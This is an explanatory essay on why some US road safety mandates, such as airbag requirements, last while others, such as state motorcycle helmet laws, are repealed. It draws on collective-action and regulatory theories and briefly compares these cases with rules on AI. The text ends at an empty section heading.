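# Organized resistance to safety mandates and what it implies for AI rules

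## Safety mandates, who imposes them, and what it means for one to last

A safety mandate is a legal duty to use, install or do something in order to reduce injury or death. Americans encounter most of theirs on the road. States require drivers to buckle up, federal regulators require carmakers to fit airbags, and some states require every motorcyclist to wear a helmet. Most of these rules came after 1966, when Congress created the first federal agencies for vehicle and highway safety. Nearly all met opposition. Some survived and are now so ordinary that few drivers think about them, while others ended within a few years.

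Neither the number of lives a safety rule saves nor its popularity explains well whether it lasted. Motorcycle helmet laws are the clearest example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards, estimates that a helmet cuts a rider's risk of dying in a crash by 37 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety*, a 2008 study for Congress, 81 percent of vehicle occupants and 51 percent of motorcyclists in a NHTSA survey favored universal helmet laws, which cover every rider. Yet Congress twice adopted and later repealed incentives for states to pass such laws, and the number of states with one fell after each repeal.

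Only 17 states and the District of Columbia have a universal helmet law, which covers all riders, according to *Motorcycle helmet use laws* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Thirty more states cover only some riders, usually the young, and three have no helmet law. *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows* (IIHS, 2024) reports an estimate by IIHS statistician Eric Teoh that 22,058 more riders would have lived if every state had had a universal law from 1976 to 2022. That is 11 percent of all rider deaths in those years. Teoh modelled helmet use in each state with and without a universal law and then applied the 37 percent reduction in the risk of death from wearing a helmet, so the total depends on how many riders would have obeyed.

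In October 2022, a university survey of 8,000 Nebraskans found that 81 percent favored keeping the state's universal helmet law and 12 percent favored repeal, according to the state transportation department's *Nebraska Motorcycle Information Packet* (2023). Seven months later, the legislature voted 41 to 0 for LB 138, which included the repeal, as RideApart's *Nebraska Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal Isn't Law Until January 2024* (2023) reports. Riders aged 21 and over who have taken a safety course may now ride without a helmet. About 105,000 Nebraskans, roughly one in twenty, held a motorcycle license in 2021, and many of them presumably never lobbied anyone, but some did. *Nebraska's motorcycle helmet law repealed*, in the local newspaper The Imperial Republican, describes years of failed attempts and the steady work of ABATE, a riders' rights group, whose district representative called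 it "a long fight."

Support for helmet laws among people who ride every weekend may well be lower than it is in polls of riders. The Vindicator's *Support grows for laws on helmet use* covered a 2006 national poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted helmets required, including a clear majority of riders. But 45 percent of the whole sample said they had driven a motorcycle, far more than the share of people who own one, so the poll's "riders" included many people who had only tried it.

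States tightened their seat belt laws in the same years that they loosened their helmet laws, although opponents of both spoke of personal freedom. Every state except New Hampshire now requires adults to wear seat belts. Observed belt use rose from 58 percent in 1994 to 92 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Traffic Safety Programs* (2024). Airbags, which the car industry resisted for years, have been required in all new passenger vehicles since the 1997 model year.

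### Use mandates and equipment mandates

Part of the explanation may be what a rule requires and who must comply. A use mandate, such as a helmet law, governs what a person does each time. Riders must comply on every trip, in public, and the police must catch those who do not. An equipment mandate, such as the airbag rule, governs what a manufacturer builds into a product. The carmaker complies once, at the factory, and the buyer pays for it in the price of the car. NHTSA can check compliance by testing vehicles from a small number of companies, whereas a state has to watch the roads to enforce a helmet law.

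Seat belts are subject to both kinds of mandate. Federal rules have required manufacturers to install them since the late 1960s, and state laws, most of them passed much later, require people to wear them. The gap between the two was a problem because a belt protects only someone who wears it.

The legal form of a rule does not determine how people experience it. In the 1970s, federal regulators let carmakers meet a crash protection rule with an interlock, a device that stops a machine from working until a safety condition is met. In this case, the car would not start until the driver had buckled up. The rule was legally an equipment mandate, but drivers experienced it as a use mandate every time they turned the key. Congress banned the interlock in 1974.

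### Who holds which power

In American road safety law, the federal government mostly regulates vehicle equipment, while the states mostly regulate how people use it. Congress writes the statutes on vehicle safety, and NHTSA sets the detailed standards under them. The agency may start a rule on its own, on an order from Congress or in response to an outside petition. It must then publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, and publish a final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. If it changes the proposal in ways the public could not have foreseen, it must ask for comments again. A single proposal can draw hundreds of thousands of comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), which gives anyone with a following a way to slow a rule down.

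States license drivers, write traffic laws and enforce them. The federal government can require manufacturers to install seat belts but can't require drivers to wear them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2019) explains that this is because ordinary driving does not involve interstate commerce, the usual basis for federal regulation. Commercial truckers do work in interstate commerce, so federal rules limit their driving hours.

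Eltorai, Simon and colleagues (2016) would like to go past this limit. In *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States*, they propose a direct national helmet law, arguing that riders crash outside their home states and that public funds pay for most of their care. They write as medical researchers and do not work through the constitutional question. Congress has so far gone through the states instead, using conditional funding, under which a state loses federal money if it does not pass a given law.

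States appear more likely to comply with a federal safety mandate when they stand to lose more money. Congress withholds highway construction money from any state that does not set the drunk-driving limit at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08, and every state has complied. Two other rules cover open alcohol containers in cars and minimum penalties for repeat drunk drivers. A state that breaks either one keeps its money, but some of it moves from construction to the state's safety programs. In fiscal year 2024, 12 states were out of compliance on open containers and 21 on repeat offenders. The three rules differ in more than their penalties, so this is not a clean test, but the pattern is what one would expect if legislatures weigh the money. In recent years Congress has mostly offered grants and left the penalties alone.

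The District of Columbia is an exception, because Congress can legislate for it directly. Two bills before Congress in November 2026, S. 5274 and H.R. 10067, would repeal the District's helmet rule. In *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle Helmet Requirement in DC*, Austin (2026), writing for the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objects that Congress would be overriding the city's elected government. Austin counts seven motorcyclists killed in the District so far in 2026, nearly a quarter of its road deaths.

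### Feasibility, durability and the ways a mandate fails

A safety rule is feasible if a government can enact it, and durable if it stays in force and keeps its strength afterwards. Helmet laws were very feasible for a while, with no state having one in 1966 and 47 having one by 1975, but they were not durable. Airbag requirements were hard to enact but have lasted. About a quarter of a century passed between the first federal rule that would have brought airbags in and the year when every new passenger vehicle had to have them, and nobody has removed the requirement since. A proposed rule therefore has to be judged on whether it would last as well as on how easily it would pass.

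Repeal is also only one of the ways in which a mandate can fail, and perhaps the most visible one.

- Nobody enacts it. In December 2011 federal advisory panels recommended that medical examiners test severely obese truck drivers for sleep apnea, a breathing disorder that leaves people drowsy by day. As of January 2024 the truck safety agency had not proposed a rule. An attempt in the Senate in 2005 to restore the federal pressure for helmet laws also went down to defeat.
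- Regulators delay it. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules; by 2022 the agency had issued six, all of them after their deadlines. Its staff then fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. NHTSA has also announced a two-year extension for the rule that will require automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself to avoid a collision.
- Legislators weaken it. Most states that gave up universal helmet laws kept a partial one for the young, as Nebraska did.
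- Nobody enforces it. The amended Nebraska law made helmet violations secondary offenses, so an officer can write a ticket only after stopping the rider for something else. Congress did something similar for livestock haulers, who object to the electronic devices that record truckers' driving hours. Each year since 2017 it has forbidden the truck safety agency to spend money on enforcing that requirement against them.
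- Users defeat it. In 2007, 97 percent of riders in states with universal laws wore a helmet, but observers judged that 23 percent of riders there were wearing one that did not meet the federal standard, against 8 percent elsewhere. Sellers market such headgear as "novelty" helmets. Truckers used to hide illegal hours in the paper logs they filled in themselves, which is why safety groups wanted the electronic devices.
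- Legislators repeal it. Congress did this to the federal helmet incentives in 1976 and again in 1995. With the interlock it went further and barred regulators from requiring the device again.

These failures reinforce each other. A helmet law limited to young riders covers fewer people than a universal one and is also harder to enforce, because an officer cannot tell a rider's age at a glance. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2008 that in states requiring helmets only for minors, fewer than 40 percent of the minors who died in motorcycle crashes were wearing one. Counting statutes therefore overstates how much protection has lasted, because the count includes laws that no one enforces.

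### Four road cases and two kinds of AI rule

Four American cases cover most of this range. States adopted universal helmet laws to keep their highway money, and most repealed or narrowed them once Congress stopped threatening to withhold it. The seat belt interlock reached new cars in the mid-1970s, and Congress outlawed any requirement for it in 1974. Seat belt laws spread after 1984, when the Transportation Department offered to drop a planned requirement for automatic protection if states covering two thirds of the population passed them. Those laws have grown stricter since. One administration withdrew the rule that led to airbags, the next revived it, and a third withdrew it again. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government could not abandon the rule without a proper explanation. The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) outlines this sequence.

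Two kinds of rule now applied to artificial intelligence can be compared with these safety mandates. An AI restriction limits how people build, release or use AI systems, such as a law requiring companies to test a model before releasing it or a ban on a particular use. Mandated automation instead requires a machine to act, or to override a person, for safety. For example, the United States has required electronic stability control on every new passenger vehicle since the 2012 model year. The system automatically brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid or a rollover.

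AI restrictions and mandates to automate appear to resemble different kinds of road safety rule. Most AI restrictions would apply to companies, as equipment mandates do, though some would also apply to the people who use the systems. Mandated automation applies to manufacturers too, but the driver may notice it, and a machine that overrides its owner's choices is somewhat like a car that will not start. The division of powers between federal and state governments also partly carries over. NHTSA's *Model State Policy*, a fact sheet on highly automated vehicles, kept safety standards for new vehicles as a federal task and left licensing, traffic law, insurance and liability to the states.

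Car safety rules are useful to study because their record is long, while most AI rules are too new to show whether they will last. The road cases span more than half a century and several changes of party in Washington, and their winners, losers and death tolls are known. They offer at least a chance to see which features of a rule, or of its opponents, were associated with its survival.

The comparison could still mislead. Riders without helmets mostly endanger themselves, which gave the claim of personal freedom much of its force, even though others often pay the hospital bill. Many of the harms that AI restrictions address would fall on people who never chose to use the system, which might make the restrictions easier to defend. However, defenders of an AI restriction may struggle to show that it has prevented anything, because AI has no equivalent to the annual count of motorcycle deaths.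 GHSA (2026), the association of state highway safety offices, reports that 6,228 motorcyclists died on American roads in 2024, 2.2 percent fewer than in 2023. The opponents also differ, since a national federation of motorcycle clubs and a company that sells AI models have different goals and methods.

The four cases all come from one country and one area of its law, and people remember them because the fights over them were loud. NHTSA also sets standards for brake hoses and rearview mirrors, and nobody campaigned over those.

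## Why a small organized group can defeat a large majority

Most safety rules face no organized opposition, because nobody loses enough from them to start a campaign. The people who do campaign against a rule are usually far fewer than the people it protects. It seems odd that they win so often in a democracy, where each of them has only one vote.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a shared grievance will not necessarily organize, even if they all agree on what they want. Political scientists had assumed that they would. *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) describes David Truman's 1951 argument that interest groups form more or less spontaneously once some change has disturbed people's lives and they notice that they share the problem.

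### Olson's condition

Olson's argument concerns collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to obtain them. The repeal of a helmet law is one, because it frees every rider in the state, including those who never wrote a letter or paid dues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of cleaner cars. Everyone would benefit if everyone paid a little more for a car that polluted less, but a person who does not pay breathes almost the same air as if they had paid.

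Olson then worked out when a single member would find it worthwhile to obtain the good alone. Call the gain to the whole group V, the cost of obtaining it C, and one member's fraction of the gain F. The member receives F × V and pays C, so acting alone makes sense only if

F × V > C, or equivalently F > C / V.

In words, the member's fraction of the group's total gain must exceed the ratio of the total cost to that gain. Somebody in a small group with a lot at stake may well meet this condition, but almost nobody in a group of millions does.

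Suppose a rule costs five companies $100 million a year each and is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people. The companies lose $500 million a year and the public gains $1 billion, so the country is better off with the rule. Suppose also that a campaign to defeat the rule, or to save it, costs $20 million. Any one of the companies would gain by paying for the whole campaign to defeat it, because the rule costs that company $100 million a year.

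The campaign would cost 2 percent of the public's total stake, but each person holds only one hundred-millionth of that stake, which is two million times too small to justify paying for the campaign alone. If everyone gave 20 cents, they would cover the cost and each come out $9.80 ahead. But each person does better still by keeping the 20 cents, because one contribution won't change the outcome. The public can therefore lose even if no one is ignorant or lazy.

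Olson argued that unselfishness does not solve the problem either. He compared giving to a mass cause with trying to hold back a flood with a pail. A generous person who wants to make a difference will look for a cause where their effort has a visible effect.

Small groups also have trouble cooperating. Each company pays the full cost of any extra spending but gets only a fifth of the gain, so it spends less than would be best for the industry. If the companies differ in size, the largest pays most of the cost and the others contribute little. If the campaign cost more than $100 million, no company would pay for it alone, and the five might fail to agree on how to share the cost. Still, five companies can negotiate directly, whereas a hundred million people would first have to find one another and pay for an organization.

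Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson argued that they do so by offering a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributes. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and for help with malpractice suits, and its lobbying was a by-product. Industries often need no such incentive because they have so few members. According to figures Olson took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, 153 of the 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members, and 6 percent of American drivers belonged to the American Automobile Association.

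### Regulation as a contest between pressure groups

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and benefits from it. To get a favorable rule, the industry must give a political party the votes and resources it needs. Voters who lose only a few dollars each will not spend time learning about the rule, so politicians act on many strong preferences of minorities and neglect the weak preferences of majorities.

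One of Stigler's tests used state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where more farmers owned trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were longer, since trucks were less of a threat to railroads on long hauls. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results are consistent with a contest between interest groups, although better roads would also justify heavier trucks on engineering grounds.

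Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now associate the idea with it. Stigler acknowledged that some rules hurt the industries they govern, but he called these exceptional. That claim was awkward in 1971 because Congress had been passing product and workplace safety laws since the late 1960s, as Cornell, Noll and Weingast (1976) describe in *Safety Regulation*. It is hard to believe that manufacturers had sought all of those laws.

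Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a formula. Suppose that a rule benefits n voters out of a total of N and costs the rest something. Let f be the net probability that someone who gains will support the politician responsible, and h the net probability that someone who loses will oppose that politician. The politician's majority is then

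M = n × f − (N − n) × h.

In Peltzman's model, how likely each winner is to support a politician depends on how much that person gains after paying for organization and for efforts to calm the losers. Spreading a benefit over more people widens the base of support but shrinks each person's share, and a larger group costs more to organize. Politicians therefore tend to favor small groups. But even a group that wins outright gets less than it wants, because past some point, taking more from the losers reduces the politician's total support.

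A politician can do even better by treating members of the same group differently, sparing those who would react and burdening the rest. Peltzman was writing about prices and taxes, but partial helmet laws look like an example. They exempt adult riders, who can vote, but still require helmets for teenagers, most of whom cannot.

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) models two groups, one that pays a tax and one that receives a subsidy. Each spends money on political pressure, and its influence depends on how its pressure compares with the other's. A group keeps spending until another dollar of pressure brings back only a dollar. The result depends on the size of each group and how efficiently it turns money into pressure, which includes how well it deals with members who do not contribute.

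The outcome also depends on deadweight cost, the loss that a tax or subsidy causes beyond the money it moves. If a subsidy worth $1 to its recipients costs taxpayers $1.50, the taxpayers have more at stake than the recipients. Higher deadweight costs therefore encourage taxpayers to resist and discourage the subsidized group from pressing for more.

A good safety rule reverses this arithmetic. If we treat the cost of compliance as the tax and avoided injuries as the subsidy, the public in the five-company example gains $2 for every $1 the companies lose. In Becker's model this gives the public an advantage, which is one reason Becker thought pressure groups could push governments toward correcting real market failures. But the advantage matters little if the people who would gain the $2 never organize, and under Olson's condition they will not.

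### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that a single pattern could cover all regulation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, for his 1980 book of the same name, he sent students to study how government agencies worked. He wanted to test economic theories he thought misguided, above all capture theory. The last chapter of his book sorts policies by whether a few people or many bear the costs and whether a few or many enjoy the benefits.

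| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight. *The airbag rule, once insurers pressed for it* | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody must rouse the public against an organized opponent. *Helmet laws; the airbag rule against the carmakers* |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and few people notice. *Repeal of helmet laws* | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organize, so general opinion counts for more. *The seat belt interlock; seat belt use laws* |

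Helmet laws appear twice because Wilson's categories describe changes in policy, as Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. Passing a helmet law burdens riders for the sake of a wider public that shares the medical bills, though riders gain protection. Repealing it gives riders something they want at a small cost to everyone else. This makes repeal politically easier than passage, which affects how long such a law lasts.

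The airbag rule at first imposed costs on a few manufacturers and promised benefits to millions of future passengers. Then insurers, who pay for crash injuries, organized in support of it, and both sides could afford lawyers. A law requiring a handful of AI developers to test their models would also start with costs concentrated on a few companies and benefits spread across many people.

Seat belt use laws impose a small burden on nearly every driver and benefit nearly all of them. But carmakers had a large stake in these laws after 1984, because if enough states passed them, carmakers would be spared the automatic protection rule. A rule can therefore have majoritarian politics among the people who must obey it and still have a wealthy client behind it. The interlock had no such client, and it annoyed people in every congressional district, so legislators knew about the annoyance without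 hearing from lobbyists.

### Why riders are a puzzle

Riders do not clearly belong among Wilson's few. They are a small part of the public but a much larger group than an industry of five companies, and little of what each rider loses under a helmet law is money.

Suppose that repeal was worth $100 a year to each of Nebraska's roughly 105,000 licensed motorcyclists, and that a lobbying campaign cost $200,000. Together the riders would gain $10.5 million a year. But the campaign would cost 2,000 times one rider's yearly gain, so nobody would pay for it alone, and no single contribution would decide the result. By Olson's reasoning, the riders should have done nothing, like the consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers he listed among the groups with no lobby.

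A small group can win partly because people join for reasons other than the result. Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson, in *Incentive Systems* (1961), distinguished material rewards from solidary and purposive ones. Solidary rewards, such as company, status and fun, come from taking part. Purposive rewards come from working for a cause one believes in. Robert Salisbury, in *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969), described the founder of a group as an entrepreneur who offers members a bundle of benefits in return for their dues and time. Some of these benefits are expressive, meaning that members get satisfaction from stating a belief in public even if nothing changes. For example, a rider who enjoys a rally at the state capitol is rewarded however the legislature votes.

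Olson accepted some of this. He wrote that people value their friends' good opinion and can lose it by shirking. He thought this pressure works only among people who know each other, so a large group can use it only as a federation of small ones. His example was veterans' organizations, whose local branches ran clubs, taverns and dance halls, and whose political power was a by-product of this social life. Olson also noted that a group formed for another purpose has already done the work of organizing.

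Motorcyclists fit this description better than the hypothetical crowd of 105,000 strangers does. They had clubs, group rides and rallies before any state required a helmet. A rider who wanted to fight a helmet law could start with people who already met on weekends, and the others would notice if somebody stopped turning up. Even so, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics notes that groups that overcome the difficulties of collective action through good leadership usually need quite some time, which fits the years of failed attempts in Nebraska.

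The explanation's weakness is that it can be stretched to fit any case. Olson declined to rely on moral motives because nobody can prove why a person acted, and a theory that counts every satisfaction as a reward can never be proved wrong. The point about clubs is easier to test, since a researcher can count the clubs that existed before a rule and check whether resistance was stronger where there were more of them.

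Riders also show that an organized minority need not be an industry. Wilson made this point against capture theory in 1980, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reproduces. He wrote that if airlines try to capture the agency that regulates them, we should expect professors to try to capture the National Science Foundation.

### Intensity

A minority can have more influence than its numbers suggest by organizing, or simply by caring more about an issue, even without an organization. Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) whether a majority that hardly cares about a question should prevail over a minority that cares a great deal. He doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably identify such cases. Elections may do so roughly, because people who care intensely about an issue are more likely to choose a candidate because of it.

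Let O be the number of people who oppose a rule and S the number who support it. Let p be the share of opponents who will vote for or against a legislator over this one issue, and q the share of supporters who will. A legislator who wants to keep the seat sides with the opponents when

O × p > S × q.

In a district of 10,000 voters who split as Nebraskans did in the 2022 survey, 8,100 people support the helmet law and 1,200 oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters vote on the issue, they cast 162 votes. The opponents cast more than that if over 13.5 percent of them vote on it. Peltzman's M is negative exactly when the opponents cast more votes than the supporters, if f and h stand for the share of each group that votes on the issue.

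Those voting shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones in Nebraska. The inequality shows that a legislator could sensibly vote for repeal against the polls. It can't by itself explain a vote of 41 to 0, particularly on a bill that also dealt with other things.

In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), Seth Hill develops a theory of elections in which candidates sometimes side with a minority that cares intensely about an issue, because they can be more certain of winning its votes. In the chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, he chooses assumptions that rule out the usual explanations for why majorities lose, leaving only intensity and competition for votes. Majorities still sometimes lose in this model. Money and lobbyists may make such losses more common, but on Hill's account they are not necessary.

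Candidates do not know in advance which voters care about an issue, however. Voters have to show them, and Hill argues that they do so through political action. Spending an evening at a hearing takes little effort, but an indifferent person will rarely do it. Organization makes it easier to attend, because a club can tell its members when the hearing is and drive them there. It may also make a group look more intense than it is. A legislator who sees 300 riders outside the capitol can't easily tell how many came because they care about the issue and how many came to ride with the club.

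Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), in *Issue Publics*, revive the political scientist Philip Converse's related idea that some segments of the electorate have settled views on one topic. An ordinary poll tends to hide these voters because it gives every answer the same weight. A survey on a helmet law therefore gives a legislator O and S but not p and q.

Hill thinks democracy can be working properly when a majority loses, since the minority's losses may outweigh the majority's mild preference. Goidel, Davis and Gaddie, reviewing the book in 2023, guessed that most readers would not accept all of Hill's conclusions. Their doubt seems especially apt for safety laws. A family that will lose someone in a crash next year would feel very strongly about the helmet law if it knew, but it doesn't, so legislators never hear that strong preference.

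### When the majority wins

Small groups do not always beat large ones, as the existence of airbags shows. Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) argues that the view associated with Olson misreads the record, because diffuse interests such as those of consumers often prevail. He argues that the main difficulty in influencing policy is persuading legislators that a cause is legitimate, and that organizing people is secondary. A company that wants a favor has to show that the favor serves somebody else. Advocates for a diffuse group can make that case more easily, and they gain strength when they form what Trumbull calls a legitimacy coalition with regulators or part of an industry. His evidence comes from farm policy in Europe and pharmaceutical policy in the United States, where he finds that industry had less power than people think.

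Car safety offers similar cases, and Wilson's idea of the policy entrepreneur helps to explain how they begin. Such an entrepreneur takes up the cause of unorganized people, finds a scandal or crisis that gets their attention, and puts opponents on the defensive. The standard example is Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, accusing carmakers of selling dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologized before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed the first federal vehicle safety law that year.

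Nader had no mass membership in 1966, and the drivers who stood to gain had paid no dues. Wilson's entrepreneur can succeed without an organization as long as the press and a few legislators are interested. By contrast, the entrepreneur in the appendix that Olson added in 1971 succeeds with a large group by finding selective incentives that hold it together. Olson also conceded in that appendix that politicians looking for votes may propose measures that help people who have no lobby.

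This method is hard to sustain, because newspapers lose interest in a scandal within months, while a carmaker will still employ lawyers in Washington ten years later. Entrepreneurs may therefore be better at getting a law passed than at protecting the detailed standards that follow, unless they leave behind an organization or an ally with money.

Concentrated interests also lose in areas without injuries to publicize. Stigler had cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had admitted no new major airline since 1938, as proof of what an industry could obtain. Congress ended that protection in 1978, over the objections of most big airlines. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, revisited Stigler's theory in light of such reversals.

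### What the theories predict for a safety mandate

Taken literally, Olson's theory predicts the opposite of what happened in the two best-known vehicle safety cases. A rule that burdens a few manufacturers should be in the most danger, and a rule that burdens hundreds of thousands of scattered riders should be fairly safe. But the airbag requirement has lasted, while most states with universal helmet laws dropped them. The theory better explains why carmakers were able to hold off a lasting airbag requirement for so long. It also better explains the loss of helmet laws if one treats riders as a federation of clubs.

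Stigler's theory focuses on whether an industry can profit from a mandate. A safety standard may last because large companies have already paid to meet it and want their smaller rivals to pay too. On this view, the moment to watch for is when manufacturers start to support the mandate. Peltzman's version suggests that most fights will end in a compromise, such as an exemption or a weaker standard. State helmet laws seem to fit this pattern, since most now cover only some riders.

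Becker's model implies that mandates which save far more than they cost should attract stronger support and last longer. Helmet laws do not fit this prediction easily. The IIHS estimate of the deaths that universal laws would have prevented implies a very large benefit, yet states repealed the laws, probably because most of the benefit went to riders and the riders who organized did not want it. A model in which each group presses for its own gains can explain this only if riding without a helmet counts as a gain that outweighs the risk.

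Under Wilson's grid, rules won by a policy entrepreneur are at risk once public attention moves on, and rules that annoy nearly everybody are at risk as soon as they take effect. According to the intensity argument, how much a rule bothers each person matters more than how many people it bothers. A driver who pays a little more for a car with airbags may never think about the rule again, but a seat-belt interlock gave the same driver a reason to be angry every morning.

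Trumbull's account implies that a mandate is most secure when its supporters include a regulator and at least some of the companies it binds. Insurers were therefore important in the airbag case, because they wanted the rule for their own reasons and could also truthfully say that it saved lives. Helmet laws had the support of insurers and doctors too, so such an alliance is evidently not always enough. The riders had their own claim to legitimacy, personal freedom, which carmakers could not invoke very convincingly against airbags.

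## Federal highway money and the rise and repeal of state helmet laws

States passed most of their helmet laws to keep federal highway money, so the riders who later campaigned for repeal were mostly attacking laws that legislators had passed to meet a federal requirement.

### The threat, 1966 to 1976

The Highway Safety Act of September 1966 required each state to run a traffic safety program that met federal standards set by the Secretary of Transportation. On July 10, 1967, the Secretary issued a motorcycle standard that required an approved helmet and eye protection for every rider and a helmet for every passenger. *Repeal and Modification of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation* (Lynn, 1978), a review for Virginia's highway safety office, reports that a state without a matching law stood to lose all its federal highway safety money and 10 percent of its federal highway aid.

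Within seven years 47 states had complied. California passed nothing, and Utah required helmets only above 35 miles per hour. Illinois passed an acceptable law, but its supreme court struck it down in 1969, calling helmet use "essentially a matter of personal safety." Some accounts give 48 or 49 states, apparently because they include Utah, Illinois or both. Michigan repealed its law in 1968, the first state to do so according to Claims Journal's *State by State Look at Motorcycle and Bicycle Helmet Use Laws* (2013), but it had one again by the mid-1970s.

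Riders first fought the laws in court. By Lynn's count, they brought challenges in the appellate courts of 35 states and took the issue to the US Supreme Court five times, but only one favorable ruling, in Illinois, stood. Judges elsewhere generally accepted that the public pays for crashes. One federal court wrote in 1972 that after an injury "society picks the person up off the highways." The courts mostly treated helmets as a question for legislatures, so riders had to pursue their case politically.

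On July 13, 1975, the Secretary gave notice of plans to penalize California, Illinois and Utah. The department appears not to have used the penalty before, and two of the three states were awkward targets. Illinois faced a fine for a decision of its own supreme court, which its legislators could not simply vote away, and California had the largest delegation in the House. The Congressional Research Service notes that the approaching penalty was part of the reason Congress gave for ending it. The Senate voted to end the penalty on December 13, 1975, as Eltorai and colleagues record, which may be why some writers date the change to 1975. The change became law on May 5, 1976, as Public Law 94-280, less than ten months after the Secretary's notice.

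The amendment barred the Secretary from requiring states to make riders or passengers aged 18 or over wear helmets, but left federal power over younger riders unchanged. It did not call for any state to repeal its helmet law. Lynn reports that Congress assumed the states would keep their laws, since the evidence for helmets was strong and the courts had upheld the requirement.

### The first repeals

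According to Lynn, 19 states repealed or weakened their helmet laws between May 1976 and October 1977. Connecticut, Iowa, Colorado, Washington, Oregon and Maine repealed the requirement for riders of all ages. The other thirteen limited it to certain age groups, usually riders under 18.

In January 1978, Lynn counted nine full repeals and 14 partial ones. The nine include Illinois and Nebraska, where a note to Lynn's table says the state supreme courts ended the laws, although the text of the review says this happened only in Illinois. The total also includes Rhode Island and Arizona, whose repeals Lynn dates to May 1975, a year before Congress removed the penalty. If those dates are right, some legislators had already stopped believing the penalty would be imposed. By 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service, 27 states had repealed their mandatory laws.

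Governors in Maine, Nevada, Texas and South Carolina vetoed repeal bills, but only Maine's legislature overrode the veto. Nevada still requires every rider to wear a helmet, while Texas and South Carolina later exempted adults.

Many states seem to have taken the age limit from the federal amendment. Of the 14 that Lynn lists as having narrowed their laws by 1978, 11 now require helmets only for riders under 18, according to the IIHS table. Of the other three, Utah has raised the age to 21, New Hampshire has dropped its law, and Louisiana again requires helmets for all riders.

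### A weaker penalty and a slower wave

Congress tried again in 1991 with a milder law that offered grants to states with universal helmet laws and set a penalty, to start in fiscal year 1994, for states without them. The government would have moved 3 percent of a penalized state's highway aid into the state's own highway safety program, much as it now does with states that break the federal rule on open alcohol containers. People often mistakenly describe this penalty as a loss of the money.

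Congress repealed the provision in 1995, about two years after the transfers were due to begin. In 2005 it rejected an attempt to restore the transfers and created a motorcycle safety grant of about $6 million a year. A state qualified by meeting any two of six conditions, such as offering rider training or running an awareness campaign for drivers. Having a helmet law was not one of the conditions. Forty-four states received grants in 2006.

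About 25 states had universal laws when the second penalty ended. Nine have since repealed them, although Louisiana later restored its law. *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries by state*, a study of injury data, gives the dates for Louisiana, Florida, Pennsylvania and Michigan.

| State | Universal law ended | Who must wear a helmet now |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 1997 | Riders under 21 |
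| Texas | 1997 | Riders under 21 |
| Kentucky | 1998 | Riders under 21 |
| Louisiana | 1999, restored 2004 | All riders |
| Florida | 2000 | Riders under 21 |
| Pennsylvania | 2003 | Riders under 21 |
| Michigan | 2012 | Riders under 21 |
| Missouri | 2020 | Riders under 26 |
| Nebraska | 2024 | Riders under 21 |

Several of these states attach further conditions for adults, such as insurance or a safety course.

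This wave was much slower than the one in the 1970s, with six repeals in the seven years from 1997 to 2003 compared with 19 changes in a year and a half. One likely reason is that the milder penalty had persuaded fewer states to pass laws they did not want. Another is that the states with universal laws in 1995 had chosen either to keep them in the 1970s or to reinstate them later.

The latest repeals took years of attempts. In 2007, Nebraska riders backed a bill to exempt everyone aged 21 and over, and its supporters hoped that 22 new state senators would take a fresh look at the issue (Insurance Journal, 2007). The legislature voted for repeal 16 years later. In Missouri, the House passed repeal bills that stalled in the Senate. One version would have exempted insured riders aged 21 and over who had held a license for two years or taken a course (Insurance Journal, 2016). Missouri's current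 law sets the age at 26, so riders eventually won less than that bill had offered. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of compromise.

### The count now, and the bills on Washington, D.C.

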